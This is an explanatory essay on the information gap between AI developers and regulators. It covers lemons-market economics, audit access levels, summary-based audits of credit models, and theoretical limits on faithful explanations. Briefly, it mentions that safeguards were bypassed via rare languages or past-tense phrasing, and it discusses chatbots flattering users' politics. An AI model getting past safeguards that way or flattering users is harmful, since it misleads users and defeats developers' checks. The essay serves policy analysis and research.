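# The information gap between AI developers and regulators, and what explainability research can close

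## Who lacks what information about an AI model, and why

An information asymmetry exists when one party knows relevant facts that another does not. The companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have this advantage over nearly everyone else. They know what data went into a model, what problems came up during development and how it performed on their own tests. Users, regulators and downstream developers (companies that build products on someone else's model) know only what the developer publishes and what they can learn by trying the model themselves.

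Unlike most sellers, AI developers do not fully understand their own product. They often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer or predict what it will do in a situation they did not test. Explainability research addresses this problem by trying to produce understandable accounts of how models work, but it does not by itself make a company share what it knows.

### Information asymmetry in economics

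Economists often illustrate an information gap with used cars. An owner who has driven a car for a year knows whether it is a bad one, a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives an example in which this destroys the market. Suppose the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every sale could leave both sides better off. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer can then expect a car worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. Lowering the price does not help, because the better cars leave the market as it falls, so nobody buys a car at any price.

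The market for AI models can suffer from what economists call adverse selection. If customers cannot see how safe a model is, a developer that spends heavily on safety cannot charge for it, and a more careless competitor will undercut that developer.

The other classic harm is moral hazard, which arises when the better-informed party can act unseen. Insured drivers may take less care because the insurer pays for the damage and cannot watch them drive. An AI developer that has promised thorough testing can cut the tests short to release a product sooner if nobody outside can check. Regulators of ordinary industries know the problem well. *Market power and regulation* (2014), the Nobel Prize's summary of the economist Jean Tirole's work, explains that regulators lack information about firms' costs and the quality of what they deliver, which often gives the firms an advantage.

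Economists have also found partial solutions. A seller of good products can signal their quality by taking a costly step that a seller of bad ones would not find worthwhile. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) stresses that such a signal works only if its cost differs sufficiently between good and bad sellers. A dealer's guarantee meets this condition because guaranteeing lemons is expensive. A promise of careful testing in a company's safety document does not, because a careless company can make the same promise at the same cost. Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1986 that a regulator who does not know a firm's costs can offer it a menu of contracts, designed so that each kind of firm picks the one intended for it out of self-interest.

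These cures assume that the informed party knows the truth about its own position, which is often false in AI. Akerlof's paper describes a similar case, in which buyers and sellers are equally unsure about the quality of each car. They still trade, at a price that reflects the expected quality, but people may end up driving cars that break down.

### Where the gap comes from

A large AI model is stored as a file of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training gradually adjusts them until the model does well on some measure, such as predicting the next word of a text. Anyone who has the file can copy it, but the weights are hard to interpret because the model represents information across a great many of them at once and few mean anything alone. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output, according to the *International AI Safety Report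 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Their techniques for examining a model's internals require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead when misused. Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet offer a robust figure of that kind for an AI model.

Training data is the next source of the gap. Outsiders can learn where the data came from, under what terms, and how the developer processed it only if somebody kept a record and is willing to show it. Companies usually publish little. They have legitimate reasons, including intellectual property and security, but silence can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work. Developers lack some of this information too. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024)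 cites researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. Companies that had trained on those datasets presumably did not know it was there. The contents of training data also shape what a model can do. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research in which filtering the data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats.

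Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody deliberately trained in and that people find only after training or release. It arises partly because the training objective is a rough approximation of what the developer wants. Predicting the next word, for example, only partly overlaps with giving accurate, helpful answers. The safeguards that developers add afterwards do not cover every input. Researchers have bypassed them by writing in a language that was rare in the training data or by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

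Testing before release reveals only some of a model's flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models extra training to make them sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a developer that looked only at benchmarks would have missed the problem before release.

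### Secrecy, shared ignorance and the expertise gap

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) offers the best way to sort these cases. It distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the nature and scale of machine learning itself. The paper predates the current generation of models and discusses algorithms that filter spam, detect card fraud and score credit.

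Burrell's division applies here with small changes. Secrecy covers facts that the developer knows and withholds. The expertise gap covers information that is available but that the recipient lacks the skill, staff or time to use. Shared ignorance covers facts about a model that nobody knows, including its developer. This category is somewhat wider than Burrell's third form because it also includes the unexamined contents of a dataset and behaviour that has not yet appeared.

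Each cause of the information gap needs a different remedy. When developers keep information secret, the remedy is disclosure. For example, leading companies have internal models more capable than anything they sell. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of such models. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that regulators may need facts such as a model's computing budget to establish jurisdiction, and may have no power to demand those facts until they have jurisdiction.

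Disclosure rules cannot reveal what developers themselves don't know. If a law required a developer to explain exactly why its model gave a certain answer, the developer could often give only a plausible guess today. Research is needed to fill these gaps, but research alone would not make developers share what they already know. The *International AI Safety Report* states that policymakers would still lack critical information held by developers even if the scientific gaps closed.

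Regulators need skilled staff to close the expertise gap, but such staff are hard to hire. Private companies pay more, as von Knebel notes in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, and most of the relevant knowledge is held by the firms that need regulating. He worries most about what he calls information capture. A company can overwhelm a regulator with complex material or select the evidence in its own favour, and a regulator without its own experts has to take the result on trust. He cites Boeing, which won the right to certify much of its own work before the crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft. Borrowing experts from industry is quicker than training them, but it creates conflicts of interest. Advisory panels can also favour industry. The European Union's expert group on AI ethics had four ethicists among its 52 members. Most of von Knebel's evidence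 on capture comes from outside AI, but the mechanism does not depend on the product. Disclosing more to an understaffed agency may therefore only give it more material that it cannot assess.

### What each audience needs to know

*AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024) records a meeting of officials, companies and academics in Singapore. It distinguishes users, who want a general understanding of an AI system before they rely on it, from companies deploying the system, which need details of the data and the model. Regulators want to check whether the system complies with the law. The table gives one question for each audience and each source of the information gap.

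| Source of the gap | Users | Regulators | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that people can copy but not read | Why did the bank's system reject my loan application? | Does the system rely on race or sex, or on something that stands in for them? | Which part of the model causes the fault in our product? |
| Training data of unrecorded or undisclosed origin | Did the developer train the model on my photographs? | Did the developer have the right to use these copyrighted books? | Do the people in the training data resemble our job applicants? |
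| Behaviour that appears only after training | Will the chatbot agree with me when I am wrong about my medicine? | Could the model give dangerous help that the tests before release failed to reveal? | Will the safeguards still work in the languages our customers write in? |

Users seem to be the worst served by current transparency practices. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it or build with it, and 56 policymakers and policy advisers. Only 28% of users thought that current practices reflected their needs very well, against 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The policymakers' figure may understate what regulators lack, because the researchers recruited most of that group through personal networks, and someone who advises on AI policy may never have had to check a company's claim about a model.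 The three groups largely agreed on what transparency should achieve, above all accuracy and privacy, so their ratings differ more because of what they get than because of what they want.

Developers also lack information about their own models. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, points out that they may not know where and how others use their systems. The developer of an image generator, for instance, cannot do much about deepfakes without hearing how people have adapted the tool and what harm has followed. A few models now underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, and the hospital or bank will usually see a failure before the model's developer does. Organizations that use these models therefore have to pass information back to developers as well as receive it from them.

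### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

In this field, an explanation is a simplified account, meant for people to understand, of why a model gave an output or how the model works. Explainability is the extent to which people can give such accounts of a model, and also the research that produces them. Interpretability is research that explains a model by studying its internal computations. Transparency is broader than either and means openness about the whole system, including its data, its tests and the fact that AI is in use.

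Chen uses the example of Alice, whose bank rejects her loan application after an AI system assesses it. The bank is being transparent if it tells her that AI was involved and what data it used. It gives her an explanation if it tells her which factors counted most against her. Interpretability would involve a researcher finding the computation inside the model that lowered her score.

People use "explainability" and "interpretability" in different ways. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners and researchers, 10 of whom took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. Its literature review found that some authors treat the two terms as synonyms and others separate them, with no consensus on how they differ. *Transparent AI* (2025) associates interpretability with how a model works internally,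 while NTIA, following the US standards institute NIST, uses the word for how people make sense of a system's outputs. A company could therefore meet a demand for "interpretable" AI in NTIA's sense without anyone having examined the model's inner workings.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports more transparency but says that transparency does not guarantee accountability or redress. For example, an applicant may learn exactly why a bank refused her a loan and still not get one.

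### Levels of access

How much an outsider can learn about a model also depends on the access its developer grants. Casper and colleagues define the levels of access that most later discussion uses. Black-box access lets an outsider only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the model's weights and internal activity and, in Casper and colleagues' definition, also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Grey-box access falls between the two and takes many forms, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Documentation access, which they call "outside-the-box" access, covers records of the model's training data, source code, design decisions and internal test results.

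White-box access does not include documentation access. An auditor with all of a model's weights could study its internal workings and still not know who collected the training data or on what terms. An auditor with the full records but no weights would know this but could not study the internal workings. Definitions vary slightly between authors, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, though typically not the data.

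Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access leaves out a great deal, because no one can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. Queries can reveal failures but never prove that there are none. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With white-box access, the auditor can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity whether a user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no probe can tell, the model probably lacks the information it would need to flatter them. That is stronger evidence than many harmless conversations, although a probe may also fail because the auditor built it poorly.

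*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should at least be able to run black-box tests. These tests show what a system does without requiring a theory of how it works inside. This position is compatible with the case for going further, which is that black-box tests give solid evidence only about the inputs someone tried.

Developers' standard objection to wider access is that models and trade secrets could leak. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work on site under confidentiality agreements, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They concede that nobody has yet designed a remote connection that is comprehensive, flexible and secure.

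### Explanation tools in private hands

Interpretability methods need access to a model's internals. For the most capable commercial models, only the developer has this access unless it chooses to share it. Casper and colleagues expect little sharing without legal requirements, because developers have strong incentives to limit what outsiders can reach. Better tools could therefore widen the information gap. If a new method lets a developer find a flaw that nobody knew about, and the developer keeps quiet, it now knows something the regulator doesn't. In Akerlof's terms, a market in which everyone was equally unsure has become one where only the seller knows which cars are lemons. The developer can also choose which findings to publish, and a regulator without its own tools or staff cannot tell whether those findings are representative or were selected to make the model look good.

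However, a developer that finds a flaw can fix it, which makes users safer even if they never hear of it. A developer that understands its own model also has information to disclose, and a scheme like Laffont and Tirole's, which relies on firms acting on what they know, cannot work with a firm that knows nothing. Outsiders can build skill in the same methods by practising on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. But regulators still can't learn from this what is inside a closed model, especially one that a company uses only internally.

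## What theory says an overseer can learn from a simplified explanation

A regulator with full access to a model still cannot read billions of weights, so it has to work from a simplified explanation, which always leaves something out. Economists and computer scientists have studied what a regulator can learn from such an explanation, and when it would do better to ban models that are too complex to explain in full. Their results are mathematical and depend heavily on assumptions about the firm, the regulator and the question the regulator wants to answer.

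### Auditing a complex model through a summary

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) treats oversight as a problem of delegation. A principal lets an agent build a prediction model because the agent has the technology, but the two want different things. In the paper's main example, the principal is a financial regulator and the agent is a lender. The lender wants a credit score that predicts repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator also wants accuracy, but would give up some to narrow the gap between the average scores of majority and minority applicants.

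The regulator first picks a few variables and specifies how the score must relate to them. The lender may then use its data to train any model that meets the specification. The regulator sees only a summary of that model, consisting of the coefficients from a linear regression of the model's scores on the chosen variables. This might reduce a model with hundreds of inputs to five numbers. Many different models produce the same five numbers, so the regulator cannot tell those models apart.

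If the lender cares only about accuracy, measured by squared error, its best response is to follow the regulator on the part of the score that the summary captures and set the rest as it prefers.

The alternative is to ban complex models and allow only those that the summary describes in full, such as a regression on five variables. The regulator then controls the whole model but loses the accuracy that a complex one would have provided. Call the lender's preferred score f and the regulator's preferred score g. An audit leaves the regulator with the part of the disagreement, f − g, that the summary variables cannot reproduce, while a ban loses the part of g that the permitted variables cannot reproduce. Blattner and colleagues prove that the audit is better for the regulator exactly when its loss is the smaller of the two, so a ban makes sense only if the disagreement is harder to capture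 with a few variables than the regulator's preferred score is.

By the same reasoning, a regulator should ask for a summary based on the variables that best reproduce f − g. For a regulator worried about racial gaps, these are the variables that best predict which group an applicant belongs to, even if they predict repayment poorly. Explanation tools, including most feature-attribution methods, usually aim instead to account for as much of a model's average behaviour as possible.

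Some differences between the parties don't require an audit. Suppose a hospital buys a screening tool from a vendor that developed it on other patients. The two agree on how likely each kind of patient is to have the disease, but they see different numbers of each kind. A flexible model that is right about every kind of patient suits them both. A simple model has to accept more errors on some patients to reduce errors on others, and the vendor and the hospital would disagree about which errors to accept. This assumes enough data on every kind of patient, which is often lacking for rare conditions.

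In an earlier version of the paper, Blattner and colleagues argue that it is generally a mistake for a regulator to ignore explanations and punish bad results instead. Loan defaults may rise because a lender was reckless or because of an unforeseen recession. A careful lender that expects punishment in either case will protect itself by turning away every risky applicant. An explanation of the lender's model helps the regulator distinguish bad intentions from bad luck.

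### A worked example

Suppose a lender computes its score as 3 × income + 1 × postcode, where "postcode" is a numerical rating of the applicant's neighbourhood. Income and postcode are independent, and each has a variance of 1. The variance of the score is then 3² + 1² = 10, of which income contributes 9, or 90%. The one-variable summary with the best overall fit therefore uses income, with a coefficient of 3.

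This summary is useless to a regulator who suspects that postcode stands in for race, even though it is good by the usual measure, because a lender that ignored postcode would produce the same one. A summary based on postcode would account for only 10% of the variance, but the regulator would see a coefficient of 1 and could require the lender to reduce it to 0.

In this example a ban would work equally well, because the regulator's ideal score is 3 × income, and a rule that allowed lenders to use only income would produce it. Complex models become worth keeping when they contain useful information that is hard to summarise. Suppose the regulator's ideal is instead 3 × income + 2 × H, where H is a complicated pattern in the applicant's repayment history that no single variable captures. Like the other variables, H has a variance of 1, and it is independent of them. The policies now compare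 as follows.

| Policy | Score that the lender uses | Regulator's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 3 × income + postcode + 2 × H | 1 |
| Audit with a summary based on income | 3 × income + postcode + 2 × H | 1 |
| Audit with a summary based on postcode | 3 × income + 2 × H | 0 |
| Ban on everything except income | 3 × income | 4 |

The ban removes the postcode, but also a much larger amount of useful information. If the lender gave postcode a weight of 2.5 instead of 1, the audit based on income would leave an error of 6.25, making it worse than the ban, while the audit based on postcode would still leave no error. A ban can therefore do better than an audit based on the wrong variable. It can do better than a well-chosen audit only if the conflict is spread over more variables than the summary can hold, as it might be if a lender inferred race from dozens of small details of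 how people shop. With a one-number summary, the regulator can settle a conflict that lies along one dimension, but it gets only part of what it wants when the conflict involves more.

### A test on credit records

Blattner and colleagues tested the policies on about 300,000 credit-bureau files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. Each file had 518 variables, and the task was to predict whether the person would default within two years. The complex model used boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables, and both summaries also used five. No model received the applicant's race. The researchers inferred it from names and addresses to measure the gaps. They assumed the lender would approve anyone whose predicted probability of repayment was at least 85%.

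| Credit score | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no oversight | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, audited with the general summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, audited with the targeted summary | about 0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's preferred version | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's preferred version | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

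Without oversight, the lender approved majority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. The general summary, chosen to explain repayment overall, cut the gap to 0.9 points, and the targeted summary nearly eliminated it. The paper's introduction says the simple model reduced the gap "by only 1.0 percentage points", but its detailed results show that 1.0 point was the gap remaining under the regulator's preferred version. The simple model therefore reduced the approval gap almost as much as the general summary did.

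The stronger argument against the simple model is its lower accuracy. Its error was 22% higher than the unregulated complex model's, compared with 10% higher for the model under the targeted audit. However, the audited model's gap of about zero depends on the lender's approval cutoff. A gap of 4.0 points remained in the scores themselves, slightly more than under the regulator's simple model. That could matter to an applicant whose score also sets the interest rate.

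A second test, in which the regulator cared about losses in a recession, gave less reason to target the summary. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people whom lenders had recently turned down for a credit card would all default in a recession and that none would otherwise. The error in a recession was 0.178 without oversight and about 0.156 with either summary. The two summaries contained similar information because the variables that predict default in general also identify the people who would default in a recession. They differed more in the race test, where the general summary relied on records of missed payments and the targeted one added variables about access to credit, such as a person's average credit limit. Targeting seems to matter most when the regulator's concern has little to do with what the model mainly predicts.

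"Simple" here means a linear model limited to five variables. A linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to the 0.0934 of the boosted trees, so most of the simple model's added error came from limiting it to five variables rather than from making it linear. Nobody can take in 518 coefficients at a glance, but such a model is far easier to examine than a neural network. A regulator choosing between policies in this market would also want to see the 518-variable linear model in the comparison.

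The test also gave the regulator a great deal of knowledge. To work out what coefficients to demand, the researchers trained the regulator's ideal model on the same data the lender had. An agency with the data and staff to do this would already have closed most of the expertise gap. An agency without them might demand the wrong coefficients and make the score worse.

The lender in the test was also cooperative. It wanted accurate predictions and had no wish to discriminate or to deceive the regulator. The July 2021 version by Blattner and colleagues described a harsher test, in which the lender builds the most distorted model that will still pass the audit. That version gave no results because the data provider was reviewing them. The figures above come from the 2023 revision, which uses the cooperative lender instead. They are good evidence about honest firms whose aims differ from the regulator's,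 but much weaker evidence about firms that try to evade an audit.

### Firms that choose how explainable to be

A firm has some control over how easy its algorithm is to understand, and *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) makes this the central decision in its model. The algorithm may commit misconduct without the firm's knowledge. Pricing algorithms, for instance, might learn to keep prices high without being told to. In this model, explainability is the extent to which people can identify such misconduct. It helps the firm find and fix problems before the regulator arrives, but it may also help the regulator find any that remain.

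The firm chooses its level of explainability, x, and the probability that its algorithm complies with the rules, p. It wants to minimise

C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F.

C(x) is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would naturally be. Ψ(x, p) is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises. The last term is the expected fine. The firm pays F if its algorithm misbehaves (probability 1 − p), the regulator audits it (probability m), and the audit detects the problem (probability η(x)).

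Suppose there is a 20% chance of misconduct, the regulator audits half the time and the fine is €4 million. If an audit of an opaque algorithm detects misconduct 30% of the time, the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × €4 million, or €120,000. If greater explainability raises the detection rate to 60%, the expected fine doubles to €240,000. All else equal, the firm will invest in explainability only if doing so saves it more than €120,000 in compliance costs, after paying for the investment. Otherwise it will prefer to stay opaque, and may even obfuscate, which here means making the algorithm harder to understand than it would have been without regulation.

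If explainability does not help the regulator audit, the conflict disappears, and the threat of an audit always encourages firms to understand their algorithms better. This is similar to the case where a developer studies its model's internals privately and gives auditors only black-box access. At the other extreme, if the regulator cannot detect any misconduct in the firm's ordinary technology, the firm invests in neither explainability nor compliance.

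A regulator might require firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are. A firm that has invested in explainability is more likely to comply, so the regulator can audit it less often, and the prospect of fewer audits can give firms a reason to invest. But the regulator may be tempted to audit firms with explainable algorithms more often, because those audits are more likely to succeed. Lambin and Raizonville call this regulatory opportunism. When fines are small, and explainability helps auditors a lot but hardly lowers the cost of compliance, mandatory disclosure makes firms' algorithms less explainable and the firms less compliant.

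They suggest several solutions. The regulator could promise not to single out explainable firms, or the law could require firms to prove their innocence, so that opacity would no longer protect them. A minimum standard of explainability would also help, though someone would first have to define and measure it. Their suggestion to leave firms alone when audits encourage obfuscation is less convincing. In this model, a firm that faces no fine has no reason to comply unless misconduct hurts its own business, so its algorithm might be easier to understand but do more damage.

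The paper contains no data on real firms. It presents the model as an explanation for why most machine-learning algorithms are black boxes, but also notes that the best-performing methods are often the hardest to explain. A firm that wanted only accuracy would therefore end up with an opaque model too. The model shows that firms can have a motive to hide behind complexity, but other evidence is needed to establish that they do.

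### Why a short explanation cannot be complete

Even a developer and a regulator who trusted each other completely would face a limit on what an explanation can convey. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once:

- The environment is complex, so no short rule produces the right output for each input.
- The model performs well.
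- People can interpret the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful, which means that a fixed procedure can recover from it, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability that the model gives to every possible output.

"Interpretable" is hard to define mathematically, so the proof replaces it with "short". An explanation must be short enough to read before anyone can understand it, though a short one may still be baffling. A model's weights, together with the code that runs it, are a completely faithful explanation of the model, but they are too long to read. A small model with a billion parameters typically takes up 16 billion bits, and Suzuki and Wang calculate that a person reading day and night for a year could read about 4 billion.

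The proof rests on an idea from data compression. Measure the complexity of an output y, given an input x, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces y from x. This is the Kolmogorov complexity, C(y|x). Now suppose you want to send y to a friend who already has x, and you have a completely faithful explanation of a model that assigns y the probability Q(y|x). You send the explanation, and your friend uses it to reconstruct the model's probabilities. Then you send a code for y. Standard coding methods give short codes to likely outputs, so that one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes about 10 bits, and in general the code takes about −log Q(y|x). The explanation and the code, plus a fixed decoding routine, amount to a program that produces y. That program cannot be shorter than the shortest one, so

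length of explanation − log Q(y|x) ≥ C(y|x),

apart from some smaller terms. A good model gives the right outputs a high probability, which makes −log Q(y|x) small. If the right outputs are also complex, the explanation has to be long.

The inequality rules out short complete explanations only in some environments. The results of a thousand fair coin tosses are complex, since almost no sequence of tosses has a description much shorter than itself. But even a perfect model needs about a thousand bits to encode them, which accounts for all of the complexity, and "each side comes up half the time" is a complete explanation. A complete explanation must be long when the output is complex and the model can still predict it. In Suzuki and Wang's extreme case, the environment always produces the same long, patternless string. A model can predict the string only by storing it, so a complete explanation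 of the model has to contain it too. Large language models have memorised a vast number of facts that do not follow from one another, and a complete explanation would have to include them all.

The bound is rather weak for any single question. A program can always contain the answer and print it, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of the answer, and the inequality cannot require an explanation much longer than that. The bound becomes severe when one explanation has to cover a great many questions at once. Nobody can calculate how severe, because no general method exists for computing Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem matters only if human language is complex enough, which Suzuki and Wang acknowledge is a hypothesis. The hypothesis is plausible, given that text generators performed poorly until models became very large.

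The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations. It sets no limit on explanations that are right about 99% of a model's behaviour, or entirely right about one part of it. Suzuki and Wang advise explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application and designing regulation on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete. A regulator should therefore be suspicious of any developer that offers a short and complete account of a large language model. No developer could comply with a law that required such an account.

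### Incompatible explanations of the same observations

An incomplete explanation can also be wrong in a way that no amount of data of the same kind will reveal. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes this problem, which statisticians call non-identifiability. If two incompatible explanations predict exactly the same observations, no one can tell from those observations which is true.

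Their example comes from epidemiology. Suppose a city records 1,000 cases of a disease. Doctors may have detected 10% of 10,000 infections, or half of 2,000. Both accounts fit the recorded figure, but they call for different policies. Counting cases for another year would not help if the same ambiguity applied to every new case.

Let O stand for everything recorded and Z for something hidden, such as a job applicant's diligence. The records determine p(o), the probability of each observation, but not q(z|o), the probability of each hidden state given what was observed. There are infinitely many choices of q, and each produces a complete account, p(o) × q(z|o), that matches the records exactly. Mukundan and colleagues apply this to a hiring system that accurately predicts how long people will stay in a job. People may leave because they lack diligence, but also because of bad working conditions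 or better offers elsewhere. The system's accuracy doesn't show which of these causes lies behind a low prediction, so an employer who takes it as a sign that the applicant lacks diligence may be wrong. Publishing the source code wouldn't help, because it shows how the system reached the prediction, not what the prediction means about the applicant.

A regulator can run into the same problem with a summary of a model. Suppose income and postcode in the earlier lending example have a correlation of 0.5 instead of being independent. One lender scores applicants as 3 × income + 1 × postcode, and another as 3.5 × income. If the regulator regresses each score on income alone, the first lender's coefficient absorbs part of the effect of postcode and comes to 3 + 1 × 0.5, or 3.5. The second lender's coefficient is also 3.5, so the regulator gets the same summary for both lenders even though only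 the first uses postcode.

Unlike the epidemiologist, the regulator can submit two applications to each lender that are the same except for the postcode. The first lender's score will change and the second's will not. Mukundan and colleagues stress that non-identifiability always depends on the question, the assumptions and the available evidence. A new kind of evidence can therefore resolve it. Questions about what a model computes are generally easier to answer than questions about hidden traits of the people it assesses, because an overseer can run the model again with a changed input, while an employer cannot observe how an applicant's career would have gone under a better manager.

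The problem reappears when researchers try to describe a model's inner workings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many circuits, meaning small parts of the network, reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had several valid interpretations. Two different algorithms passed the standard test, in which researchers alter the network's internal values and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that in larger models, too, reasonable changes in the analysis can change which circuit researchers find.

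How much this matters is debatable. Méloux and colleagues point out that one could take the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model, whether or not it is the only one. That seems right for an engineer fixing a fault. A regulator about to penalise a company has more reason to worry, because the company can reply with a different explanation that fits equally well.

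A regulator can sometimes act without deciding between candidate explanations. When the evidence supports only a range of possibilities, Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the proposed action is justified across the whole range. If a vaccination campaign makes sense at both 2,000 and 10,000 infections, the city can start it without knowing the true number. Similarly, if postcode has a substantial role in every explanation that fits a lending model, the regulator can act on that and leave the remaining disagreements to researchers.

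### When one property is enough

Most regulatory questions concern one property of a model, such as whether a score depends on postcode. That question has a short answer even if the model has a trillion parameters, and Suzuki and Wang's theorem does not prevent a regulator from finding it. The regulator does have to ask a precise question.

Suppose a lender replaces postcode with a number coding the shops where an applicant spends money. The number has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with postcode. Two applications that differ only in postcode will now receive the same score, so the lender will appear to have stopped using it. But if shopping has a weight of 1 and everything else in the score is unrelated to postcode, a regression of the scores on postcode will give a coefficient of 0.8, nearly what it was when the lender used postcode directly. The regression detects substitutes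 for postcode as well as direct use, which is all that the paired applications test for. Which test the regulator needs depends on whether the law forbids the use of postcode or the unequal results, and no explanation method can determine what the law forbids.

Properties also differ in how hard they are to check, so a regulator may understand a simple explanation but be unable to confirm it. A regulator can estimate an average, such as the gap in approval rates between two groups, from a sample of a few thousand applications. The claim that a chatbot never gives instructions for making a nerve agent is just as short, but no number of harmless conversations can prove it.

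The regulator also has to know which property to ask about, because a targeted summary requires someone to suspect a problem already. When nobody does, a general summary may be the best available, and the results from the credit data are somewhat encouraging. The general summary there took no account of race but still removed most of the gap in approvals. This was possible because missed payments and similar records are correlated with race in the American data, and because two of the general summary's five variables also appeared in the targeted summary. In the first lending example, where income and postcode were independent, the general summary did not help the regulator at all. A general explanation can expose an unexpected problem only if the problem shows up in the features that the explanation keeps.

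## Experiments on people who must choose and rely on AI systems

Theories of oversight usually assume that people use information about a model correctly once they have it, an assumption that experiments can test. In some experiments, participants use labels to choose among AI systems of uncertain quality. In others, they see an AI system's answer with an explanation and decide whether to accept it. Labels have helped people fairly reliably, but explanations have a more mixed record because they often make people trust wrong answers as well as right ones.

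### Lemons and voluntary disclosure

Hidden quality can destroy a market, as in Akerlof's model of used cars, but not if bad products are rare enough. Suppose a good AI system is worth $27 a month to a customer and a bad one $4.50, and a good system costs $15 a month to provide. Customers who cannot tell the two apart will pay only the average value. If 30% of systems are bad, the average is 0.7 × $27 + 0.3 × $4.50, or $20.25, and developers of good systems can stay in business. If 60% are bad, the average is $13.50, so those developers lose money and leave. Only bad systems then remain, and the price falls to $4.50.

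Akerlof counts this lost trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, because sellers who pass off bad goods as good harm honest sellers as well as their own customers.

Good sellers can set themselves apart by proving their quality. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer can prove its score at no cost. If no developer discloses its score, customers assume a score of 50, so every developer above 50 gains by disclosing. Customers then expect the silent developers to average 25, which gives those between 25 and 50 a reason to disclose too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unraveling, and if it always worked, regulators would not need to require disclosure.

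Unraveling requires customers to be suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game in which one player held private information and could reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback. The informed players' guesses about how the others would react were accurate on average, and they withheld information accordingly.

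With AI, customers also may not know whether a silent developer has bad test results or never ran the test. A developer that expects a bad result may even prefer not to run it. Developers can also publish only their best benchmark scores. As a result, disclosure often stays partial, and model cards, the documents developers publish to describe their models, vary widely in how informative they are.

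### A simulated market for AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much partial disclosure helps. Each of the 330 participants, recruited online, faced 30 decisions: classifying ten skin images as benign or cancerous, accepting or rejecting ten loan applications, and judging whether ten hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. A new set of systems appeared each time, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it. Participants earned 30 coins, worth £0.10, for each correct decision and learned after every decision whether it was right.

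The researchers simulated the AI systems. Good ones were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the condition, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy on a test, which was either about 90% or about 65%. All the good systems had the higher figure, but so did a third of the bad ones. These represented systems that do well on a benchmark but fail on new cases because of poor training data. A last group of 30 people, who all faced nine bad systems out of ten, saw both accuracy and data quality, so they could identify a good system with certainty.

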